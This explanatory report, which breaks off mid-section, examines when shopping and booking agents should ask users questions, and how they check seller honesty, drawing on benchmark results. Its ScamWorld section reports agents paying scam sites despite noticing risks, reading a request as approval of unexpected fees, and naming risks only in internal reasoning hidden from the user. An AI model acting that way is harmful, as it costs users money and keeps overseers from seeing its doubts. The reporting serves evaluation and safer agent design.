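An agent's probabilities are well calibrated if they match how often it is right. Of the purchases it is 80% sure about, for example, 80% should suit the user. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. If an agent is 90% confident about each of 100 purchases and 60 of them are right, its error is 30 percentage points.

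Good calibration isn't enough for deciding when to ask. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out, an agent that gets 70% of its purchases right and reports 70% confidence every time has no calibration error. But because its confidence is the same for every purchase, it doesn't help identify the ones the agent should ask about.

Language-model agents tend to be too confident. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of prompting agents to state their confidence, and with all three, the stated confidence consistently exceeded the agents' success rate. The paper suggests that agents tend to justify an action they have already chosen. The confidence scores were still useful for ranking decisions by certainty, but not as probabilities unless someone first corrects them against past results.

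Suppose the agent puts the chance that the user would accept a refurbished machine at 95% when it is really 70%. It will value the question at 5% of $60, or $3, instead of $18. If an interruption is as bad as losing $5, the agent will buy the machine when it should have asked first.

This kind of error is easier to correct with a confidence threshold than with value of information. If an agent's "95%" usually means 70%, its maker can raise the threshold to 97% and get sensible behaviour, at least for purchases with similar stakes. Value of information multiplies the probability by an amount of money, so the probability itself must be accurate. The maker can keep records of past purchases and replace each stated probability with the share that turned out well. Dong and colleagues found their models reasonably calibrated for animals and less so for diseases, but value of information still beat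 the best alternative with GPT-4.1 when each question cost 0.05.

Inconsistent probabilities can also make a pointless question look useful. If an agent is consistent, its probabilities after each possible answer, weighted by how likely the answers are, average out to its original probability. This may not hold for an agent that prompts a model afresh after each imagined answer. Suppose it estimates a 70% chance that the user would accept a refurbished machine, but raises this to 80% after imagining any answer to a question about drinks. The purchase then appears to be worth $52 instead of $38, which makes the question seem worth $14. This could easily happen, since a survey that *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* quotes found that agents' stated confidence becomes inflated as their context grows. A maker can test for the problem by including a few irrelevant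 questions and checking that their estimated value is near zero.

Both the agent's list of possibilities and the probabilities it assigns to them can be wrong. In the guessing games, the right answer was always among the 100 animals or 15 diseases. But a shopper might have a low shelf above the kitchen counter, and if the agent's list doesn't include the possibility that a machine is too tall, asking about height will seem worthless. REVOIR partly avoids this by writing new guesses after each reply, but those guesses still have to include that possibility.

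### Simulated users and assumed costs

Most of these results come from simulated users, which tend to be more helpful than people. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the coworker who knew the missing facts. In 43% of their replies to a wrong plan, people rejected it or hinted at the problem but didn't give the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user.

A helpful simulated user can also teach a model to ask vague questions. In Deng and colleagues' early experiments, the simulated customer revealed another part of the goal whenever the model asked something like "Is there any additional information?", so the model learned to ask such questions over and over. The researchers then trained it with a stricter customer that answered them with "No, that's all", but used the helpful one for the final tests.

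Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR with a less cooperative user, who answered some questions with replies like "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's answers held up well, even when most replies were like this. Such replies are easy to recognise as uninformative, but wrong information is harder to deal with, as when a user says that any colour will do and then returns the red machine.

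The penalty for asking a question was also an assumption in every test that included one. Dong and colleagues applied the same penalty to each question, whatever its length or timing. In the tests with factual questions, REVOIR's main setting applied no penalty to questions of up to 100 words or replies of up to 50, and allowed ten questions per conversation. With those settings, a shopping agent could interrupt a user ten times during a meeting without any penalty, as long as the questions and replies stayed within the word limits.

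## When shopping and booking agents ask in practice

Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. A benchmark can test whether an agent asks sensibly only if the request leaves out some of the user's requirements, since otherwise the agent has no need to ask. The agent also needs someone to ask. And questions have to carry a penalty, or an agent that asks about everything will score at least as well as one that asks only what it needs to. Most shopping benchmarks fail at least one of these conditions.

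### Which benchmarks test asking

Knowing when to ask would not improve an agent's score on either of two shopping benchmarks. *ShoppingBench* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) puts every requirement in the opening request and gives the agent no way to contact the user. The difficulty is in the shopping, such as using a voucher or finding one shop that sells several items. GPT-4.1 did best in 2025, with 48.2%. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) takes much the same approach to whole baskets, such as the compatible parts for a gaming PC, with coupons and a budget. GPT-5.5 completed 61.2% of the 291 tasks when it could reason before answering, but only 14.4% when it couldn't.

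*WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) includes vague requests, such as one for compact keyboards suited to remote work on a laptop. A human assistant might ask how compact they should be, but the agent has to guess which keyboards the benchmark counts as correct. In an updated version, with 91 tasks across four simulated shops, GPT-5.4 completed at most 64% of the vague searches and 69% of the precise ones.

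In tau-bench, released in 2024, the agent works for a shop or an airline rather than for the buyer. A language model plays a customer with a request, such as exchanging an item or changing a flight, and the agent has to find out what the customer wants, look up their records and follow the company's rules. *CAST* (2026) counts 115 retail tasks. Current models solve most of the tasks in the successor, tau2-bench. According to *XYEval* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 90% on airline tasks and 89.5% on retail ones, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 86% and 88.6%. Questions don't lower the score, so an agent could score 90% while asking the customer far too many.

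Those scores also depend on the simulated customer. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports that the model GLM-4.5-Air solved 57% of the retail tasks with one simulated customer and 80.7% with another. When *XYEval* had customers make misleading suggestions, GPT-5.5's airline score fell from 90% to 52%, so an agent that asks must also be able to recognize bad advice in the reply. Some airline tasks had wrong reference answers, so *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) used a corrected set. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a later version, tau3-bench, keeps both the airline and the retail tasks.

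UserBench (2025) covers travel booking for people who don't state all their preferences at first. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reused its travel tasks with 20 current models and travellers of different temperaments. Every model scored between 83 and 94 out of 100 for meeting the wishes that travellers expressed. Muse Glimmer 30B scored highest on travel but had the lowest average across all six of the paper's subject areas, so a high travel score is weak evidence of general ability.

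Agents satisfied travellers who wanted detailed comparisons (98 on average) more than those who wanted a short recommendation and a chance to respond (64). UserBench's own score can also reward an agent for booking too soon, because it requires a recorded choice. In one conversation, GPT-6 Luna postponed the choice, as the traveller wished, and scored zero on it. In another, Gemini 3.7 recorded a rental car that the traveller wanted to keep provisional, and got full marks. Kimi K3 asked for confirmation first in the same task and did well on both measures.

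*ACCORD* (2026) covers shopping and travel, and includes preferences that people will relax, that nothing on sale can meet, or that people form only when they see an option. For example, a traveller may realise they need a checked bag only when the agent mentions a fare that includes one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, but it met every preference in at most 29% of shopping tasks and 21% of travel tasks. In shopping, no model scored above 0.30 out of 1 on preferences that people form when they see an option. A direct question can't reveal these, because the user doesn't have the preference yet. *Beyond expert users* (2026) makes a similar point about shoppers in general, who often work out what they want from examples and explanations. Showing such a user three coffee machines may be more useful than asking what they want.

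Two other benchmarks are the most informative about asking. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) splits a shopper's requirements among the request, a stored profile and answers to the agent's questions. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests phone agents on errands such as booking flights and buying groceries, and counts unnecessary questions as well as missing ones.

| Benchmark | Requirements missing from the request | Agent can ask | Needless questions count against it | Best score |
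|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShoppingBench | No | No | No | 48.2% (GPT-4.1) |
| ComboShoppingBench | No | No | No | 61.2% (GPT-5.5) |
| WebMall | Vague wording only | No | No | 64% on vague searches (GPT-5.4) |
| tau2-bench | Yes | Yes | No | 90% airline, 89.5% retail (GPT-5.5) |
| UserBench travel tasks, in PersonaChatBench | Yes | Yes | Only if a traveller wants brevity | 94 out of 100 for expressed wishes (Muse Glimmer 30B) |
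| ACCORD | Yes | Yes | Only by using up 20 messages | 29% shopping, 21% travel (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| EComAgentBench | Yes | Yes | Only by using up 10 questions | 57.1% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| iPrefBench | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a separate score | 47.7% (Claude Opus 5) |

### Requirements in three places

EComAgentBench has 662 tasks, built from real Amazon products and reviews. An average task has about ten requirements: six in the request, two in the profile and two that the shopper reveals only when asked. In one task, the shopper wants a wireless charger that works with the phone standing up or lying down. The request also asks for a micro-USB connector, but describes it only as an older, one-way trapezoidal one. The profile adds that the charger should be black and work with smartphones. The shopper also wants a rating of at least 3.5 stars and a USB connection, but the agent learns this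 only by asking about ratings and connections.

The shopper is a script that gives a fixed answer when a question contains a keyword such as "rating" or "port", and otherwise asks the agent to be more specific. This makes the test repeatable, but the script sometimes misses a good question. Du and colleagues checked 651 well-aimed questions and found that 24 had failed to trigger the answer. The agent has up to 100 steps, including at most ten questions, and must recommend one product. It succeeds if it finds the intended product or another that meets every requirement.

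| Model | Success | Met from the request | Met from the profile | Met from answers | Questions per task | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1% | 80.6% | 72.8% | 68.6% | 0.3 | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% | 88.1% | 69.8% | 70.9% | 3.8 | 99.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 46.4% | 79.9% | 63.2% | 64.1% | 0.5 | 88.7% |
| GPT-5 | 39.6% | 85.7% | 58.6% | 64.9% | 2.6 | 97.7% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 36.6% | 83.5% | 57.3% | 59.9% | 1.4 | 95.6% |
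| GPT-5 mini | 31.6% | 82.1% | 56.6% | 60.2% | 3.1 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 19.5% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 2.0 | 100% |

Every model met more of the requirements in the request than of those in the profile or the answers. Almost every model read the profile, so the difficulty was mostly in using it. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a similar failure in a simulated travel task, where a user wanted "the same airline logo on every plane". An untrained agent copied the phrase into its search instead of looking for an itinerary with a single airline.

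Agents also struggled with requirements that the request implied but didn't state. Average success fell from 52% with at most one such requirement to 27% with three or more. Requirements that depended on reviews were the hardest type, often because the agent never found a review with the necessary information.

### Searching long or asking at once

Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7 ran about 15 to 17 searches per task. They asked questions in only 10–20% of tasks, and usually not before the halfway point, even though their instructions said that part of what the shopper wanted would come from answers to questions. GPT-5.4 asked in every task, about 6% of the way through, but ran only seven searches.

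The agents that ran long searches failed some tasks because they never finished them. Opus made no recommendation in about 15% of tasks. If those tasks were counted as missing every requirement, as the researchers' failure counts suggest, then in the tasks it finished, Opus met about 81% of the requirements that depended on the user's answers. GPT-5.4 met about 71%, although it asked far more often.

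Opus could do this because the intended product meets every requirement, including those the shopper hasn't mentioned. An agent that identifies this product from the visible clues therefore meets the hidden requirements without learning them. About 95% of all successful recommendations were exactly the intended product. In a real shop, the product that best fits the request may not meet the requirements the user hasn't mentioned. An espresso machine, for example, may be too tall for the user's shelf.

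GPT-5.4 did less product comparison and asked its questions before it had seen how the available products differed, which makes it harder to know what to ask. It met more requirements overall than Opus (81% against 77%) but found a fully suitable product less often, so it had more near misses. A near miss on colour may be acceptable, but a charger that isn't compatible with the buyer's device is useless.

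The benchmark doesn't count the user's time, which might favour GPT-5.4. At the earlier rates of $0.11 for a quick answer and $2 for an interruption, its 3.8 questions cost about $0.42 per task if the user is still at the screen. Opus asked only 0.3 questions per task, but they cost about $0.63 if each one interrupts the user. None of the seven models combined early questions with a long search, a combination that would probably suit a user who sends a request and then leaves to cook.

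These results cover electronics and similar products, in English, and the models are no longer the newest.

### Newer models still ask too little

Ning and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026. Each agent received a log of 3,051 past events from a fictional user's phone and could ask a simulated user questions. For each of 130 tasks, the researchers recorded which missing details were in the log and which only the user could provide. For the request "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the log contains the restaurant, but not the time or the number of guests.

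Where possible, the researchers chose hidden answers that differed from the app's default settings, so an agent could seldom succeed by leaving those settings alone. An agent is therefore less likely to succeed by luck than in EComAgentBench.

| Model | Tasks fully right | Necessary details it asked for | Share of its requests that were necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
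| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 10.6% | 70.6% |

Claude Opus 5 carried out 91.6% of the required actions, so it could use the apps well enough, but it often made the wrong choices for this user. A quarter to two-fifths of what these models asked for was unnecessary, so an agent can ask too little overall and still ask for things it doesn't need.

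Some mistakes were guesses. In its written reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, often considered asking the user but then settled on an assumption. In other cases the agent never noticed that there was a choice. When a user wanted a round trip and gave no dates, one agent left the app's pre-filled dates in place. Calculating a question's value can't prevent this kind of error, because the agent never starts the calculation. A simple safeguard is to list every field the agent is about to submit and note where each value came from.

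Models asked 2.3 times as often when the user's preferred option was unavailable. They seem to ask more reliably when they meet an obstacle on the screen than when the request leaves something out.

Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to ask before starting a task raised the share of necessary details it asked for from 26% to 85%, and the share of tasks it got fully right from 39.2% to 53.8%. However, the share of its requests that were necessary fell from 60% to 42.5%. Together, these rates imply about one unnecessary request per task, up from one in every seven tasks.

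The extra step added about 1.4 requests per task, which cost the user $0.46 if each answer takes a minute. It also raised the share of tasks completed correctly by 14.6 percentage points, so it is still worthwhile if a failed task costs the user more than about $3. If every extra message interrupts the user, that threshold rises to about $19. Booking the wrong flight easily costs that much, unlike buying the wrong brand of pasta.

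Weaker models can ask too many questions. *ACCORD* tested a prompt that made models decide before every step whether to raise an uncertainty with the user. DeepSeek V3.2 completed every travel task without the prompt but only 57% with it, because it kept asking questions until it ran out of messages. The prompt made little difference to the performance of the GPT and Claude models. Asking once at the start, with the profile available, therefore looks safer than considering a question at every step.

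### What a stored profile can answer

With a profile of the user, an agent can avoid asking questions the user has in effect already answered. When Ning and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B the 50 most relevant past events from the user's log, its accuracy on choices whose answer was in the log rose from 35% to 63%. Adding the rest of the log didn't improve accuracy. A shopping agent may therefore need only a small, relevant part of what its maker stores about the user, which is also better for privacy.

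But the log also made Qwen3.8-27B less likely to ask for details that only the user could supply. It asked for 34% of them with no history and 21% with the full log. A long record of someone's habits may make almost any guess look well founded. For example, the record shows how many guests the user usually brings to dinner, but the model still has to ask how many are coming tomorrow.

Even a complete profile of the shopper doesn't ensure a suitable purchase. *AgenticShop* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a full description of each shopper, based on real purchases and reviews, so they had no need or opportunity to ask. The agents still struggled with preferences about price and reviews, partly because they couldn't find the relevant information on live web pages.

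Profiles also go out of date. Some of Ning and colleagues' tasks involve a user who chose window seats for years but has recently switched to the aisle. An agent that picks the most common past choice will choose the wrong seat. Models made the right choices for the user less often in these tasks and in tasks where the request departed from the user's habits.

### When an answer comes too late

In the timing experiment by Gulati and colleagues, agents received missing information partway through a task, after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions a fully informed agent would need. The experiment's more than 6,000 runs covered 84 tasks in software tool use, office work and coding, but no shopping. The agents couldn't ask for the information, so the experiment tested only when an answer helps.

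The steep decline described earlier, from 0.78 success when the agent learned the goal early to no benefit by 70%, came only from the tool-use tasks. It rests on 18 combinations of task and model. The other tasks gave different results:

| Tasks with an unclear goal | Never told | Told at 10% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Office work | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
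| Coding | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

In office work, learning the goal made no detectable difference at any point, probably because the agents failed most of those tasks anyway. In coding, it still helped 90% of the way through, which doesn't fit the paper's general claim that an answer past the midpoint is worse than none. In the tool-use tasks, most of the benefit of supplying missing input data was gone by 30% (0.36, against 0.33 without the data), although a little remained until halfway.

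The researchers also let three models decide whether to ask questions in 300 sessions of office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Claude. The researchers call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, but every task had something missing, so asking in half of them isn't obviously excessive. Claude asked less often than GPT-5.2 and succeeded more often (11% against 3%), but the models differ in too many other ways for this to show that Claude's questions were better.

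To explain why timing matters, Gulati and colleagues propose an upper limit on what an answer can be worth:

Value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. If 60% of them did, the answer can be worth at most 40% of what it was worth at the start. The formula assumes that the agent can't undo those actions.

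This reasoning applies to shopping better than the percentages do. A search is easy to redo: if the user says late on that they want a built-in grinder, an agent that saved the details of 40 coffee machines can filter them again. Coding may be similar, since an agent can rewrite a file before submitting it. A payment is harder to undo, especially for a booking the user can't cancel. A shopping agent should therefore ask first about whatever most of the search depends on, and settle anything that could change a purchase before paying.

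### Planning a family trip

Suppose a parent writes, "Book flights and a hotel in Lisbon for the four of us, for a week this spring." The request doesn't mention dates, a budget or seats. The agent can read the family calendar and past bookings, from which it makes some guesses. With assumed figures, the most that each question could be worth is:

| Missing detail | Best guess | Chance it is wrong | Cost if wrong | Value of asking |
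|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 17–24 April, a school holiday | 20% | $600 | $120 |
| Budget | $4,000, as last year | 40% | $50 | $20 |
| One hotel room or two | One, as last year | 30% | $100 | $30 |
| Seats | All four together | 10% | $5 | $0.50 |

The agent should ask about the dates first, because every fare and room price depends on them. It can include its guess in the question ("Is 17–24 April right?"), which is quicker to answer than "When would you like to go?" The calendar makes this a good guess, but a 20% chance of losing $600 is far too high for the agent to book without asking.

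The agent should ask about the budget in the same message, even though that question is worth less than the one about rooms. If the agent guesses too high, the parent would notice the excessive total on the confirmation screen, so the mistake mostly wastes a search. If it guesses too low, it leaves out better hotels that the parent never sees. The parent is still at the screen, so answering a second question takes well under a dollar of their time, while asking later would interrupt them again.

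The agent can wait to ask about rooms until it has prices and is presenting the trip for approval. "A second room costs $420 more. Do you want it?" is easier to answer than a general question about rooms. The agent should ask before it pays for the flights, because a second room might take the total over budget.

The agent can use past bookings to choose the seats. The parent sat in aisle seats on all recent work trips, but last year's holiday, when the family sat together, is the better guide. The agent should pick four seats together and say so in the summary. If the flight doesn't have four seats together, the past bookings don't show what the family would prefer, so the agent should ask whether to split them up or take another flight.

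The other parent may have views too. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), which tests trips for several people, gives firm preferences twice the weight of mild ones. In its scoring, an agreed compromise, such as a higher budget, replaces the original preference. The agent shouldn't assume a compromise before anyone has agreed to it.

Suppose the parent confirms the dates and sets a limit of $3,500, but the cheapest flights cost $2,400 and the cheapest suitable hotel $1,300. The agent can find out that the trip is $200 over budget only by looking up prices, so asking more questions at the start wouldn't have helped. Before buying anything, it should show the parent the prices and perhaps suggest a cheaper week. If it buys the flights first, the family can save money only on the hotel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was worse at this kind of problem in *ACCORD*'s travel tasks, scoring 0.61 out of 1 on preferences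 that no available option could meet, compared with 0.88 on ordinary unstated preferences.

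## Checking whether a seller is honest

In the Lisbon example, the parent could supply most of the information the agent was missing. But users usually can't say whether an unfamiliar shop will send what it sells, so the agent has to find that out itself, partly from pages the shop wrote.

### How common fraudulent shops are

The espresso machine example assumed a 10% chance that the unknown shop was a fraud. Published fraud rates range from about 3% to 66%, mostly because researchers counted different groups of shops.

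Bitaab, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAMMAGNIFIER*, collected 1,155,237 shopping domains between May 2023 and June 2024. Their classifier judged 46,746 of them (4%) fraudulent, meaning that the shop sends counterfeits or nothing. The true share could be higher, because the two leading detectors they describe caught only 59% and 23% of fraudulent shops. Malwarebytes' *More than 100,000 fake stores are out to steal your card details* (2026) describes a single network, DoppelCart, whose 118,787 domains made up 2.72% of the .shop addresses that the German security company Nebty examined. The total share of fraudulent .shop addresses is presumably higher, since other frauds use them too.

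New shops with a sale in their name are much riskier. *Fake retail, courier websites target Black Friday shoppers* (Malinga, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point classified nearly one in five newly registered sales-related sites as risky this autumn. The year before, Check Point's *The Black Friday Cyber Crime Economy* put the figure at one in 11, but that was for "malicious" sites, which may be a narrower category. The platform a shop is built with also matters. In 2024 the security company Netcraft found that more than 66% of sites built with the SHOPYY platform were fake.

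An agent should start from the share of dishonest sellers in the narrowest group that fits the shop. That share might be 4% for ordinary unfamiliar shops and 20% for three-week-old "Black Friday" outlets.

Appearing in search results shouldn't lower an agent's estimate of the chance that a shop is fraudulent. Wu, Liu and colleagues found a fake ALDI store as the top sponsored result on Google in 2026. Bitaab and colleagues learned from an industry partner that about 59% of visitors to the fraudulent shops they studied came from adverts on Facebook, Google and Bing. AI search has the same weakness. TechChannel News' *Cloned retail sites seep into AI shopping results* reports that OpenAI removed copied retail sites from its search index after they had appeared in ChatGPT's shopping answers. Heute's *10.000 Fake-Shops locken mit Black-Friday-Angeboten* (2026) reports that AI assistants have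 recommended shops from another network of more than 10,000 copies.

### What each check can reveal

The times here are rough estimates for software:

| Check | What it can reveal | How a fraudster gets round it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name | A known brand at the wrong address | Trades under an invented name | Seconds |
| Domain age | A shop that opened last week | Buys an expired domain | Seconds |
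| Company registration | No such company, or one in another trade | Copies a real company's details | 1–2 minutes |
| Independent reviews | Complaints from earlier buyers | Posts fake reviews, or closes before complaints appear | 1–2 minutes |
| Payee and payment method | A private payee, or a method with no refunds | Opens an account with an ordinary payment company | Seconds, once at the checkout |
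| Refund terms | Hidden subscriptions, deposits the buyer can't get back | Copies an honest shop's policy | 1 minute |
| Price | An implausible bargain | Offers a smaller discount | Seconds |

A very young domain is a warning sign. A financial company that worked with Bitaab and colleagues linked 14,394 domains to fraudulent merchants, and 97.73% of those domains lasted less than a year. *Ctrl+Alt+Deceive* (Kotzias, Pachilakis and colleagues, 2025) tracked visits to scam sites from millions of devices and found that shopping scams stayed active for a median of 15 days.

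An old domain proves much less, because anyone can buy one. *BogusBazaar* (Marx, 2024) describes a criminal network that ran tens of thousands of fake shops, often on expired domains that still had a good reputation with Google. The network took more than a million orders worth about $50 million in three years. TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* reports that buyers re-registered roughly 65,000 expired domains a day in the first half of 2026, although many of those buyers must have had honest reasons. An agent can compare the shop with archived copies of the same address. If the site belonged to a dentist until last spring and now sells coffee machines, the domain's age is no evidence that the shop is honest.

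Checking the domain name is most useful for spotting copies of real shops. DoppelCart's shops imitate more than 44,000 brands and sometimes load product pictures from the real companies' servers, but they can't use the real companies' addresses. But the agent has to know the real address, which is harder when a brand has changed hands. Russell & Bromley lost its own website after Next bought the retailer in 2026, and ARY News' *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* notes that this makes an invented address such as "therussellbromleyofficial" more convincing.

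A company register can show that a company exists, but a fraudster can paste that company's name and number on any page. The agent needs an independent source that gives the shop's web address, such as a manufacturer's list of dealers. It can't rely on the location in the domain's registration record, which may be false. BetaNews' *Mass registration of fake online shops originates from China* describes fake shops that gave American or European locations in these records while running on Chinese networks.

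Reviews on the shop's own pages are worthless as evidence of honesty, and reviews elsewhere arrive late. If a shop is active for 15 days and promises delivery in 10, its first victims will hardly have started complaining before it closes. Lists of known scam sites also lag, but by less. In Kotzias and colleagues' data, scam domains reached such lists a median of one day after the first recorded visit. An agent with no reason to hurry can therefore check the lists again the next day, with almost no inconvenience to the user.

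The payee is probably the hardest thing to fake. Payment companies give each business a merchant ID, which it can't change at will, and their identity checks make it difficult to get many. Bitaab and colleagues ran 41,863 automated checkouts at fraudulent shops, stopping before payment, and found only 5,278 IDs. A browser extension that looked for known fraudulent IDs raised the detection rate from 59% to 77%. It can't read the ID when a shop processes cards on its own server, and some fraudulent shops switch to another domain at the checkout to hide where the sale began. A new ID also has no record of fraud. Most of the fraudulent IDs belonged to accounts at one legitimate payment company, so a familiar payment button is weak evidence that a seller is honest.

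A low price is a reason to check the seller more carefully. DoppelCart shops advertised discounts of up to 65%, while $320 for a $400 machine is 20% off, as in an ordinary sale. A fraudster can also offer 20% off, but will attract fewer bargain hunters. A professional design is weak evidence of honesty because it costs almost nothing to produce. *AI makes it easier to code websites including ones that scam consumers* (McCarty Carino, 2026) cites Netcraft's count of 100,000 AI-generated sites that impersonated almost 200 brands.

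### How agents behave on scam websites

Agents rarely run these checks unprompted. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 363 scam websites and 53 legitimate ones in *ScamWorld*. Real scam sites disappear quickly, and testing agents on them could send money to criminals, so the researchers rebuilt reported sites on their own machines. They started from 88,009 reported addresses and recovered 9,152 complete pages, nearly half of them from a web archive. They then chose sites covering 38 kinds of fraud and 26 languages, and added the missing checkout pages.

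Each run began on the site with an ordinary request, such as buying a course or booking a rental. Every scam site showed a telling sign of fraud before the final step. In one rental task, the sign was a request for a $150 deposit that would go to a private person and wouldn't count towards the rent. The deception rate is the share of runs on scam sites in which the agent took the harmful action, whatever it told the user.

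| Model | Deception rate | Stopped and warned the user | Legitimate tasks completed | Scams identified when asked | Legitimate sites called scams when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 79% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 79% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 81% | 100% | 100% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 76% | 100% | 99% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 72% | 96% | 99% | 2% |
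| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 65% | 100% | 98% | 6% |

Several of these are the cheaper models in their makers' ranges, so the leading models might do better.

The agents went ahead in 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but in only 2% of those that asked for login details, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The deception rate for shops that would never deliver, the fraud feared in the espresso example, averaged 31% and ranged from 16% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 49% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

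About half of the scam sites (186) deceived none of the models, while 13 deceived all six. The hardest fifth of the sites accounted for 67% of the deceptions. They looked like ordinary shops or services and asked for an ordinary payment. Sites that used their own brand and a plausible domain had more than twice the odds of deceiving a model. A shop like the one selling the $320 machine would therefore be one of the harder cases.

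The agents also did very little checking. In the 492 runs in which they were deceived, they typically took the final action two steps after the decisive evidence appeared. They opened a page about the company, its terms, its reviews or its contact details in only 13 of those runs. Of the 1,700 runs in which the agent correctly stopped and warned the user, 88 included a visit to such a page, and 817 ended before the decisive evidence appeared. General suspicion was enough on these sites, but it could also lead an agent to reject an honest shop that merely looks amateurish.

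The researchers also gave Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash permission to use a search engine and several website-checking services. Neither model used them in any of 100 runs. Developers can't assume that an agent with access to outside sources will check them, and may have to require it to.

### Ability, attention or permission

An inability to recognize scams explains little of this. When Wu and colleagues asked the same models whether each site was legitimate or a scam, the models identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of the sites that had deceived them. These figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the question itself hints at the answer. The models also identified how the scam worked on only a third to a half of the sites. More often they pointed to fake reviews or seals. Some of these signals appeared only on the scam sites, so they were a more reliable clue in the test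 than they would be on the open web.

Whether an agent is watching for scams seems to matter a great deal. For three of the models, the researchers added one sentence to the user's request: "Note: some websites may be scams; check before you pay ..." The deception rate fell by 24 percentage points overall, and from 34% to 2% on payment tasks. The three models also completed 3 percentage points fewer of the legitimate tasks, a loss of five runs out of 159. Four of those five were by Qwen3.8 Flash, so the size of this side effect is uncertain.

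But inattention can't explain all of the deceptions, because in 220 of the 492 (45%) the agent had named a specific risk before going ahead. One agent noted that a site required 200 roubles to release a 100-rouble bonus, then paid it. Without the warning, the three models that were later given it named a risk and still went ahead in 132 cases. With the warning, they stopped and alerted the user in 130 of those. These agents had already noticed the problem, so the warning must have changed what they did about it.

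Many of them seem to have read the request as permission. In 317 of the 354 deceptions where the agent expressed some concern, it gave the user's request as its reason for continuing, and sometimes treated a spending limit as approval of an unexpected fee. In 1,230 of the 1,700 runs where agents stopped, they gave the opposite reading, that the request didn't cover the site's terms. On 105 tasks, different models reported the same main concern and made opposite decisions. A model's stated reason isn't necessarily what caused its action, but the instruction to "check before you pay" plausibly worked in two ways: it made agents look, and it told them that the user hadn't already approved whatever they found. (What a request does authorise is a subject for the next section.)

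Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible changed the deception rate by only one point: 77 cases changed from deception to warning, and 61 changed the other way. So the agents' carelessness probably didn't come from thinking the money was fake. The result also suggests that models may not weigh the stakes without help, even when a payment is irreversible and an extra check is most useful.

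A user reading the agent's messages might not notice the problem either. In 164 of the 220 deceptions with a named risk, the agent mentioned the risk only in its internal reasoning, not in the text it wrote alongside its actions.

The deception rates may not carry over to ordinary shopping. The researchers made sure every site had a visible warning sign, which they had to add to about half of them. A real shop that never ships may show no such sign, which would make it harder to detect. On the other hand, the agents started on the scam site with no other shop to compare it with, which may have made the scam harder to detect in the study. The study also had no human comparison group. Kotzias and colleagues found that 4% of visitors to shopping scams reached the checkout, but those people hadn't been told to buy something, and most visitors to honest shops also leave without buying.

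Despite these doubts, the warning looks worth including by default. Suppose it had the same effects for the espresso machine, where a fraud loses the user $320 and refusing an honest shop loses them the $80 saving. Cutting deception by 24 points would then save the user more, on average, than they would lose from a 3-point drop in honest purchases, provided the chance of fraud is above about 3%.

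### From a quick look to an outside search

An agent can start with the cheapest checks and go further only while the result could still change what it does:

1. **Quick look (seconds).** The agent compares the domain with the brand, reads the price, and puts the direct question to the model: is this site legitimate or a scam? It stops at once if the site claims to be a brand whose address it isn't using.
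2. **The shop's own pages (about a minute).** It reads the terms and the company details, and takes the basket as far as the payment page to see the total and the payee. A shop that wants its money sent to a private person fails here. So does a hidden subscription. One agent in ScamWorld followed the small print on a supposedly one-off course, found a $29 monthly charge in the terms, and stopped before paying.
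3. **Outside search (a few minutes).** It looks up the domain's history, the company register and complaints that mention the exact web address. It also looks for an independent source that connects the business to this site.
4. **Decision.** It buys with a protected payment method, goes to another shop, or stops and reports what it found.

The first stage will usually be enough for a $10 item, but the agent should be ready to go through all four for the espresso machine.

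An agent should treat the answer to the direct question in the first stage as a reason to check further, not as a final decision. On average, the six models misclassified about 4% of legitimate sites as scams. If 4% of unfamiliar shops are frauds, then out of 1,000 unfamiliar shops the models would flag about 39 of the 40 frauds and about 40 of the 960 honest shops, so about half of the flagged shops would be honest.

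Suppose the $320 shop starts at 4%. The shares in this table are assumptions, and each row updates the chance of fraud from the row above:

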